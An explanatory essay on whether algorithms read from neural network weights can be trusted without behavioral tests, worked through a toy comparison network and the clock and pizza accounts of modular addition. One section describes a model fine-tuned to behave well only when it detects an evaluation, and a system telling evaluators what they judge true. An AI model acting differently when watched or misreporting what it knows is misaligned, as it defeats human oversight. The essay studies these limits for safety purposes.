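# Reading Algorithms from Neural Network Weights: Can Such Accounts Stand Without Behavioral Tests?

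## What it means to read an algorithm from the weights

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to work out how trained neural networks produce their answers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the answers. Nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that researchers know every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the system.

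Most work in the field relies heavily on running networks and watching what happens, but a smaller body of work starts from the weights. For some small networks, such as ones that do clock arithmetic or pick out the largest of a few numbers, researchers have recovered an algorithm by analyzing the weights and checked it mathematically. These results interest people who worry about much larger systems because they suggest a kind of evidence that does not depend on testing a system in the right situation. It is much less clear how much such evidence can establish on its own, and whether it could ever support a claim about what a large AI system is trying to do.

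### A network small enough to follow by hand

A network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the network as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), in which every layer before the last is "hidden". Each number in a layer's output comes from a unit. According to the Stanford lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The resulting intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

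Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. The invented miniature below takes in two whole numbers between 0 and 999, one token each, and outputs "fell" if the second is lower than the first and "rose" if it is higher. It keeps a running list of four numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. The computation on the input 7, 4 goes as follows.

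1. The embedding, a table of weights, turns each token into a list. The token 7 becomes (7, 0, 0, 0) and the token 4 becomes (4, 0, 0, 0).
2. The attention layer moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a value from each token's list, mixes these values in proportions called the attention pattern, and writes the mixture into the receiving token's list. A real head computes its pattern from the tokens. The single head here simply puts all its attention on the first token, copies the number in slot 1 and writes it into slot 2 of the second token's list, which becomes (4, 7, 0, 0).
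3. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each token's list separately. It has two hidden units here. One computes ReLU(slot 2 − slot 1) = ReLU(3) = 3 and adds the result to slot 3. The other computes ReLU(slot 1 − slot 2) = ReLU(−3) = 0 and adds it to slot 4. The list is now (4, 7, 3, 0).
4. The unembedding, a last table of weights, turns the second token's list into logits, one score for each possible answer. The logit for "fell" is slot 3 and the logit for "rose" is slot 4. The score is 3 to 0, so the prediction is "fell".

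For any inputs *a* and *b*, the weights give a logit of max(*a* − *b*, 0) for "fell" and max(*b* − *a*, 0) for "rose". The network is therefore right on every pair of unequal numbers, and its two logits tie when the numbers are equal. We can work this out for all million possible pairs without running the network on any of them. A mechanistic account describes the algorithm a network carries out and the parts that carry it out. A weight-derived account is a mechanistic account that comes from analyzing the weights, with little or no running of the network.

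Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit to the MLP layer, with an input weight of 1 on slot 2, a bias of −998 and an output weight of 1,000 on slot 4. The unit's activation is 0 unless the first number is 999. When it is, the unit adds 1,000 to the logit for "rose", which then exceeds any logit "fell" can reach, so the network gives the wrong answer on 999 of the million pairs. A test on 1,000 random pairs has about a 37% chance of including none of them, but anyone who reads the weights sees the extra unit at once. Large networks are much harder to read, because they have many more units and one unit can take part in several unrelated computations.

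### Why tests leave goals open

A behavioral test runs a network on chosen inputs and judges it by its outputs. Examples include benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. A goal claim is a statement about what a system is trying to bring about, meant to hold in situations where nobody has observed the system.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a simple example of two goals that can produce the same behavior. A mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. When it is there, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" require the same moves. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the second goal is also a best way of pursuing the first. However many of these mazes the mouse solves, a tester can't tell which goal it has without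 trying a maze where the cheese is somewhere else. They also prove that if distinguishing mazes are rare enough in training, a policy that always heads for the corner counts as close to optimal under the standard training objective.

Real agents have learned the wrong one of two such goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a video-game agent only for collecting a coin, which normally sat at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. This is called goal misgeneralization. How training determines which goal an agent learns is still an open research question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict the goal using agents from over 100 training pipelines, each evaluated in more than 250 unfamiliar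 environments.

Moving the cheese in the maze can settle the matter only between two goals that the tester has already thought of. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general point as a theorem. Suppose two hypotheses about a system predict the same replies in every case covered by a finite test, but different replies elsewhere. The probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and of the system's replies. Both hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the replies, so they assign the same probability to every transcript, and no rule for scoring transcripts can favor one over the other. A larger test rules out some rival hypotheses but leaves others.

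The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumptions. The theorem assumes that a rival hypothesis exists, which seems mild for a large network, and it does not establish how probable the rival is. A tester can fairly reply that all learning from experience faces the same difficulty, and that many of the rivals are far-fetched. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests find concrete failures and bound behavior within the conditions tested.

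The reply is weaker when a system can detect signs that it is being tested. To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply when the prompt openly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. But a system's behavior can differ between tests and ordinary use only to the extent that its observations reveal which one it is in. Tests that looked exactly like ordinary use would remove that difference on average, though a finite number of them could still miss rare inputs, such as 999 in the miniature.

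The rival hypothesis is plausible when the goal is honesty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements such as temperature and rainfall. Its developers can check answers about the measurements, but they have no record of sunshine. One possible system always reports its own best guess, while another gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. Both get the same feedback in training, but they can give different answers to the questions where the developers most need help. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training might still produce an honest system, but the developers would need some other way to find out whether it had.

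### What the weights could add

A network's architecture and weights determine its output on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. An analysis of the weights could therefore, in principle, support a claim about a whole input distribution (all the inputs the claim covers and how often each occurs), and researchers who derive accounts from weights hope to achieve this.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares reading an algorithm from a network's weights to taking apart a compiled computer program, where the weights are the program and the activations are its memory. A program usually has an astronomical number of possible inputs, but a programmer who takes it apart can understand what it does, because the code is a finite description of its behavior on all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description of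 its behavior. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and does not expect a standard recipe for it.

A language model's weights fix its mathematical function exactly, even though the same question often gets different answers. The answers vary partly because the software usually picks each token at random, using probabilities computed from the logits. The rest of the variation comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this remaining variation to servers that process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order of the additions. The forward pass, the computation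 that leads from an input to the logits, gives identical results when the whole batch is identical. A guarantee about a deployed system would have to allow for rounding and random choice as well as the function fixed by the weights.

### Where behavior can enter an account

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual contrast between mechanistic and behavioral approaches is misleading, because behavior enters mechanistic work at several points. Behavioral evidence can help researchers find a hypothesis, check it, and establish what the parts of the network represent. An account can depend on behavioral testing at one of these points but not at another, so it helps to ask about each separately.

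Researchers often find a hypothesis by noticing something in a network's outputs. *Position* (2026), a paper in defense of behavioral evaluation, recommends using tests to identify a pattern and then mechanistic work to investigate how the network implements it. An account is independent of behavioral testing in its discovery if the analyst reached the hypothesis without examining the network's outputs on chosen inputs. Relying on outputs to find a hypothesis doesn't weaken the finished argument, just as a proof is equally good whatever suggested the theorem. It matters more in a search for hidden goals, because if a system has never shown a bad behavior, its outputs contain no pattern that researchers could use to decide where to look.

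Dependence on behavior is most damaging when an account is being checked. The common methods are to compare the account's predictions with the network's outputs on fresh inputs, and to remove or overwrite a part (an ablation) and see how the outputs change. Both cover only the inputs that someone tried, so the argument about finite tests applies to them again. An account is independent in its checking if the argument for its correctness starts from the weights and would still hold if every record of the network's outputs were lost. If the possible inputs are few enough, running the network on all of them also proves what it does, but that proof rests on behavior alone and doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps match the network's own. A lookup table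 with a million entries would match all of the miniature's outputs but none of its steps. Comparing steps usually requires running the network on sample inputs to record its activations, even though nobody judges its outputs.

Naming the parts is the subtlest of the three. In the miniature, the label "the first number" for slot 2 follows from the embedding table and the attention head's weights. In larger networks, researchers commonly label a unit by the inputs that activate it, so the label's accuracy depends on the sample of inputs. The naming in an account is independent if each label follows from the weights and the known meanings of the network's inputs and outputs. What justifies saying that an activation represents something is a further philosophical question.

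Williams and colleagues go further and hold that internal structure explains something only once researchers have validated its role through observed effects on the whole system's output. This is persuasive for brains, since nobody has a complete wiring diagram with every connection strength. It is less persuasive for a network with known weights, because an analyst can sometimes calculate a part's effect on the output without observing it, as with the extra unit in the altered miniature. Whether the calculation remains feasible in larger networks is a difficult practical question.

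These definitions rely on two distinctions. One is between knowing how a network encodes its inputs and outputs and observing which outputs it produces. The analyst of the miniature had to know that a certain token stands for the number seven and that a certain logit stands for "fell". The designers chose these encodings, and using them is not behavioral testing. Knowing the training task is closer to behavioral evidence, because it suggests what a successful network must be doing. Knowing that the network performs the task well is knowledge of its behavior.

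The other distinction is between running a network and doing arithmetic on its weights. Running a network means feeding it a particular input and computing the resulting activations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center, instead uses the weights to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them. It passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers, whereas the usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The method so far works only on networks with random weights, before any training.

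The distinction between reading the weights and running the network is not sharp, because a forward pass is itself arithmetic on the weights. The simplest transformer that Elhage and colleagues discuss has no attention or MLP layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Multiplying these two weight matrices gives a table of scores for every possible next token after each possible current token. This table is both a complete analysis of the weights and a complete list of the network's outputs. For larger networks, the useful questions about a calculation are how many inputs its result covers and whether it takes less computation than running the network on each of them.

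## A trigonometric algorithm for modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, as the hours do on a clock, so 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer uses sine and cosine waves to add two numbers modulo 113. Their analysis made this way of studying networks widely known. Other researchers have since found the same kind of waves in many networks that do modular addition, and have partly explained why training produces them. They have also analyzed the MLP layer more fully and found that some networks combine the waves by a different method, nicknamed the pizza algorithm.

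The 2023 network has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 hidden units. It takes in two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorized these pairs early but became accurate on the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the general algorithm had formed gradually before the jump, and that the jump came as training removed the leftover memorization.

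### Adding on a circle

On a clock face the hours are 30 degrees apart, so the number *n* sits at an angle of 30*n* degrees. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the wrap-around happens automatically because 360 degrees is the same direction as 0. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. To add angles in this form, it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
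- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 7 + 8 modulo 12, the algorithm goes as follows.

1. The embedding turns each number into a cosine and a sine. The number 7 is at 210 degrees and becomes (−0.87, −0.50). The number 8 is at 240 degrees and becomes (−0.50, −0.87).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products. The cosine of the sum is (−0.87)(−0.50) − (−0.50)(−0.87) = 0. The sine of the sum is (−0.50)(−0.50) + (−0.87)(−0.87), which is 1 apart from rounding. An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or three o'clock.
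3. The output weights contain the cosine and sine of every possible answer *c*. They give *c* a logit of cos(30° × (7 + 8 − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct answer.

The third step needs only addition and multiplication by fixed weights, because cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y. The second step is the hard one for a network because it requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input.

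With one circle, the correct answer 3 gets a logit of 1, but its neighbors 2 and 4 get 0.87. A second circle helps to separate them. At frequency 5, each number is 150 degrees further round than the one before, so neighboring numbers are far apart. The network adds the logits from its circles:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
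| Frequency 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| Frequency 5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

There are 56 different frequencies modulo 113, and the network uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its logit for *c* is approximately a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is 2π/113 times the frequency. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two frequencies separates it clearly from the correct one.

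### Sorting the evidence

Nanda and colleagues support this account with evidence from the weights, activations and ablations. For the weights, they used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus a cosine and a sine wave at each of 56 frequencies, without losing any information. They applied it to each column of the embedding table, which has one entry per input number. Random weights would have components spread over all 56 frequencies, but the trained table had appreciable components at only six, five of which the later layers use.

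They then multiplied the MLP layer's output weights by the unembedding to get a single matrix that maps the hidden units to the logits. The ten waves at the five key frequencies (a cosine and a sine for each) reproduce this matrix with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall size.

Much of the attention layer can also be read from the weights. The receiving token is always the equals sign, so a head's score for a number depends only on that number, and the weights give each head a table of 113 scores. In each of the four heads, a wave at a single frequency accounts for 92% to 99% of the variation in this table. Two heads each multiply waves at a single frequency, one at 35 and the other at 52, while the other two mostly amplify the embedding. The MLP layer therefore seems to form the products at the other three frequencies.

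To study the MLP layer, Nanda and colleagues ran the network, recorded the activations of the hidden units and fitted formulas to them. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula with waves at a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. The output matrix uses ten combinations of hidden units, and each closely follows the cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. This is good evidence that the layer computes the right quantities, but Nanda and colleagues did not derive from the weights how it produces the products, which is the hardest step in the network's computation.

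They also fitted the logits, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of their variance. This is a behavioral test. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) did the same kind of fit on related networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* and call it a black-box check because it requires no access to the network's internals. Even a good fit may not show which algorithm a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from the pizza algorithm's formula and found that the trigonometric formula still explained 81% of their variance. Testing whether adding the pizza formula improves the fit is more informative. In that study's trained networks, which added modulo 31, it raised the explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for the artificial pizza logits.

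Nanda and colleagues used ablations to test whether the network depends on the waves. They tracked the loss, a measure of error that falls as the network gives the correct answer more probability. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten combinations of hidden units that the output matrix reads raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the activations of the 433 well-fitted units with their formulas raised the already tiny loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

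These results are strong evidence that the network uses the waves to compute its answers. But the simplified network has a lower loss than the original, so it computes a different function. The account therefore leaves something out, even if the missing part slightly hurts performance. Its residual error includes the remaining 5% of the variance in the logits and the 79 hidden units that fit poorly.

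Even the evidence from the weights depends partly on running the network. The single output matrix omits a direct path that carries information around the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues justified the omission by removing this path and finding that accuracy stayed the same, although the loss roughly tripled from a very low level.

Anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs, so the usual worry about untested inputs does not apply here. Nanda and colleagues evaluated it on every pair outside the training set and plotted activations over the full grid of inputs, so their labels for the hidden units don't depend on a favorable sample of inputs. Running all the pairs also establishes the network's accuracy, so nobody needed the mechanistic account to trust the answers.

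### Gromov's hand-built solution

An analyst can also start from the mathematics and write down weights that solve the task. Gromov (2023) did this in *Grokking modular arithmetic* for a simpler network with no attention and one hidden layer, whose units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Each hidden unit's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer are cosine waves that share one frequency, each shifted by an amount called its phase.

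Suppose the two input waves have the values cos A and cos B for a particular pair of numbers. The unit adds them and squares the sum, which produces the term 2 cos A cos B. This equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), so squaring creates a wave that depends on the sum of the two numbers. The output weights multiply this wave by another cosine, which yields several unwanted terms along with one that peaks at the correct answer.

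Gromov removes the unwanted terms by choosing the phases. Each hidden unit has two random input phases and an output phase equal to their sum. In the useful term the phases cancel, so the contributions of all the hidden units add together at the correct answer. Every other term keeps a random phase, so these terms largely cancel when summed across many units. The solution is approximate, but it becomes more accurate as the network gets wider and can reach 100% accuracy.

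This argument proves that weights of this form solve the task, whether or not training ever produces them. Finding out whether a particular trained network has such weights requires examining that network. Gromov also examined trained networks and found waves at the expected frequencies. For each hidden unit, he subtracted the output phase from the sum of the input phases, and the results clustered strongly around zero, as the solution requires. The match was closer in networks trained with AdamW than in those trained with plain gradient descent. The trained phases were also not independent of each other, unlike the random phases in the construction, and this improved the cancellation.

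A close match carries the guarantee over to the trained network only if one can show that the remaining differences are too small to change any prediction. For example, the correct answer in the table above leads by 1, so an error of less than 0.5 in each logit could not give a wrong answer the highest logit. Gromov instead measured the accuracy of trained networks by running them. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), which extends the construction to sums of more than two numbers, likewise describes the trained weights as only qualitatively similar to the analytic ones.

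The construction also requires someone to find the right formula. Gromov's network could learn modular multiplication too, but he had no analytic solution for it.

### Why training finds waves

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) connect the two questions more closely. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on all 529 pairs of numbers modulo 23. Each unit learned a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies. Because both input numbers pass through the same weights, Gromov's condition requires each unit's output phase to be twice its input phase. The trained units satisfied this condition almost exactly. Among units with the same frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle.

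They then replaced the ReLU in the finished network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with cubing or no non-linear function at all. The network therefore relies on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which partly justifies studying the simpler squaring network instead.

He and colleagues prove an exact formula for the logits of that simpler network, assuming that the patterns they observed hold perfectly. The trained network closely resembles this ideal. The formula has a peak at the correct answer and two false peaks, half as high above the baseline, at twice the first number and twice the second. For 7 + 8 modulo 23, up to a common factor, the correct answer 15 scores 10.5, the answers 14 and 16 score 4.75, and all the others score −1.

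Their other main result explains how the waves arise. At the start of training, a hidden unit's random weights are a mixture of all frequencies. While the weights are still small, the frequencies grow without affecting one another. A frequency grows faster when its output phase is closer to twice its input phase, and training also brings these two values closer together. Larger waves grow faster as well, so a frequency with a small early lead comes to dominate. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the dominant one will be the one whose phases are best aligned at the start. The proof covers the early stage of training in an idealized network, with squaring units, very small initial weights and training on every possible pair. It doesn't cover the 2023 transformer, which has attention and was trained on only 30% of the pairs.

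The transformer also differs in using only five of its 56 frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained networks of various designs and depths and found that those with a single hidden layer and no embedding table learn every frequency. Networks with a trainable embedding or more layers learn far fewer, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

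McCracken and colleagues also prove that a few frequencies are usually enough. For addition modulo 113, their formula implies that four frequencies chosen at random have at least an even chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than 0.4 over every wrong one. The theorem assumes that every hidden unit computes a wave, and the evidence for this assumption comes from measurements on trained networks. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies of their transformer from different random starting weights, each used a different set of three or four frequencies. An analyst therefore has to read each network separately, even after understanding the general algorithm.

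### Choosing the Fourier basis

All of these analyses describe the weights in terms of waves. This requires knowledge of the encoding, meaning which row of the embedding table stands for which number. The analyst also needs a reason to arrange the numbers in a circle and look for repeating patterns. Nanda and colleagues knew that the task was addition modulo 113, which makes waves a natural thing to try. They probably had another clue as well, since they credit their coauthor Tom Lieberum with noticing periodic patterns inside the network early in the project. But someone given the same weights with the rows scrambled, and no description of the task, would see no waves.

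This objection does not undermine the finding, because a Fourier transform only rewrites the weights and would not make a random table look as if it contained six frequencies. The objection matters more for other networks, since someone who doesn't know what a part of a network computes won't know how to rewrite its weights so that they look simple.

One response is to find a rule for deriving the right terms from the task. Chughtai and colleagues describe the trigonometric algorithm as seemingly ad hoc and show that it is a special case of a more general algorithm for mathematical structures called groups. The theory of a group supplies the patterns to look for, which for modular addition are the Fourier waves. An analyst can look up these patterns only if they already know the group.

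Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, raise the objection against He and colleagues, who assume in their theory of training that Fourier waves are relevant. Wang and colleagues try to derive the waves from the training data instead. For each first number *a*, they tabulate which second numbers occur with which answers. In modular addition, this table shifts every number by *a*. They show that while the weights are small, these tables determine the largest terms in the training updates. They then look for patterns that every one of these shifts changes only by a constant factor, and these patterns are the Fourier waves.

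For XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit, the same calculation predicts different patterns. For the numbers 0 to 63, these patterns contain only +1 and −1 and are known as the Hadamard basis. Wang and colleagues trained networks on XOR and found hidden units whose weights increasingly took this form.

The derivation is approximate and covers only the dominant terms in a particular regime of training. In a small test modulo 7, about half of the hidden units developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of these it was the frequency that the approximation predicted. The analyst still needs the training examples and their correct answers to calculate the tables, but no longer has to recognize the operation as addition.

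## The clock and the pizza: rival readings of modular-addition networks

Nanda and colleagues did not derive how the MLP layer in their network multiplies the waves for its two input numbers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a very similar network can avoid this multiplication. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with a fixed attention pattern that weighted both numbers equally. A typical network of either kind placed the numbers around circles, as in the trigonometric algorithm, and learned the task perfectly. But the two kinds differed in which pairs of numbers they answered most confidently. Zhong and colleagues traced this to different ways of combining the circles, which they named the clock (the algorithm Nanda and colleagues described) and the pizza.

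### Averaging instead of multiplying

The clock algorithm adds two angles, while the pizza algorithm averages two points. The pizza algorithm computes 7 + 8 modulo 12 as follows.

1. The embedding places 7 at 210 degrees and 8 at 240 degrees on a circle of radius 1, as before.
2. The attention layer averages the two points. Their midpoint is at 225 degrees and lies slightly inside the circle, 0.97 from the center.
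3. The MLP layer doubles the angle and keeps the distance from the center. Twice 225 is 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90 degrees, or three o'clock.
4. The output weights compare this direction with each possible answer, as in the clock algorithm, and 3 gets the highest logit.

The doubling also resolves the ambiguity between opposite midpoints. The midpoint for 1 + 2 is at 45 degrees, directly opposite the midpoint for 7 + 8, but both angles double to 90 degrees. All the midpoints for a given answer lie on one line through the center, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. An MLP layer can approximately double an angle *t* by using absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for a network to compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

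The two algorithms give an answer *c* these logits at each frequency, where *w* is 2π times the frequency divided by the modulus:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. It is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are opposite on the circle. For 1 + 7 modulo 12, the midpoint is at the center, so it has no direction. The clock formula gives a logit of 1 to the correct answer, 8, but the pizza formula gives a logit of 0 to all twelve answers.

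With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some come close. One circle in a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied had frequency 17, which puts the numbers 30 and 4 about 177 degrees apart. On that circle, the clock formula gives the correct answer, 34, a lead of 0.006 over the next-highest answer. The pizza formula multiplies every logit by 0.027, which cuts the lead to 0.00015, so a tiny error elsewhere in the network could reverse it. The network's other main circles, at frequencies 3 and 44, have factors of 0.53 and 0.34 for this pair, so the network can still use them to identify the answer. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention kept 100% accuracy with three circles.

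### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used three main diagnostics. The first, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of each input number. The responses are the same in the pizza algorithm, because only the sum of the two embeddings matters, but they generally differ in the clock algorithm. Averaged over 100 random combinations of inputs and answers, the similarity was 99.37% for the network with fixed attention and 33.36% for the one with ordinary attention.

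The second diagnostic, distance irrelevance, uses the logit of the correct answer. It divides the typical spread of this logit among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b* by its spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means *a* − *b* accounts for most of the variation, as the pizza formula predicts. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the other 0.85.

For the third, they isolated each of the three main circles in the network with fixed attention and compared both formulas with all of its logits. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the pizza formula about 99%.

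These diagnostics all require running the network, because two of them use its outputs and the gradients depend on the inputs chosen. Running all 3,481 possible pairs is easy, but the diagnostics give only indirect evidence about the mechanism. For example, high gradient symmetry follows largely from the design of the network with fixed attention. Apart from a direct path for the second number, its attention layer adds the two embeddings using the same weights, whatever algorithm the later layers use.

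The clock and pizza accounts also leave out many networks. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy, 34% had circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later work. Among the circular networks, they found a fairly sharp transition from pizza to clock as they increased the strength of ordinary attention. But the architecture did not fully determine the algorithm, since a wide network with ordinary attention also learned the pizza algorithm after several attempts.

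"The Clock and the Pizza" does read one circuit directly from the weights, in a related network without attention. For one of that network's circles, it writes out the weights of the 44 hidden units involved and combines them into a single function of the midpoint's angle *t*. A plot of this function closely matches 8 cos(2*t* + 2), a wave at twice the angle. This shows what the units compute together, but not why 44 irregular-looking sets of weights add up to a smooth wave.

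### The hidden layer as an integral

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how a transformer with fixed attention and 512 hidden units performs addition, again modulo 59. Because the attention is fixed, the input to each hidden unit is approximately a sum of one contribution from each number, which an analyst can calculate from the weights. For most units, a wave at a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in this input and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. The network uses four main frequencies. Each unit's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase, a relation He and colleagues later confirmed in simpler networks. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

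Consider a unit with input phase φ. Leaving aside the distance factor, which is the same for every unit at that frequency, its activation is ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)). Its output weight for the answer *c* is proportional to cos(*wc* + 2φ), and its contribution to the logit is the product of the two. Yip and colleagues treat each contribution as the area of a rectangle. The rectangle's height is the value of a curve at the unit's phase, and its width depends on the size of the unit's weights. Adding many narrow rectangles approximates the area under the curve, which is an integral with an exact value:

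∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), for φ from −π to π

To see why, let θ = *w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which splits into a cos 2θ term and a sin 2θ term. The sine term integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) is symmetric around zero. This leaves cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ, which equals ⅔. Restoring the distance factor gives the pizza formula, so the units double the angle only when their outputs are summed.

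A real network has a finite number of units, so its sum differs from the integral. Yip and colleagues bound this difference without running the network. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so the top of a rectangle can miss the curve by at most twice the horizontal distance from the unit's phase. They add up these maximum errors, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases. The same bound holds for every *a*, *b* and *c*. The computation needed to find it grows with the number of hidden units plus the modulus, and so at most in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas brute-force evaluation runs the whole network for every input pair.

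For the four frequencies, the bound on the error ranges from 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. Yip and colleagues checked all inputs and found an actual error of 3% to 5%. The bound is loose mainly because it doesn't account for errors cancelling between neighboring rectangles. But because it is below 100%, it still shows from the weights alone that the sum resembles the integral.

The bound does not prove that the network answers correctly, because an error of 48% could easily exceed the small lead of the correct answer over its neighbors. It also covers only part of the computation. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into |x|/2 and x/2, and bound the error only for the |x|/2 term. They leave out the x/2 term, as well as the biases and some smaller terms, all of which a bound on the logits would have to include.

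The omitted half mattered. When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the network's logits, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%. For the part of the logits that comes from the absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

The difference comes from a weaker second wave in the hidden units, usually at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the logits. For opposite numbers the first factor is +1, so the term supports the correct answer where the pizza algorithm fails. For equal numbers it is −1, so the term weakens the correct answer where the pizza algorithm is strongest. For example, if this term is 0.42 times as strong as the pizza term, the total factor in front of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) ranges from 0.42 to 0.72 instead of from 0 to 1, which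 makes the logits look much more like the clock's. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed companion circles at doubled frequencies, with the same formula.

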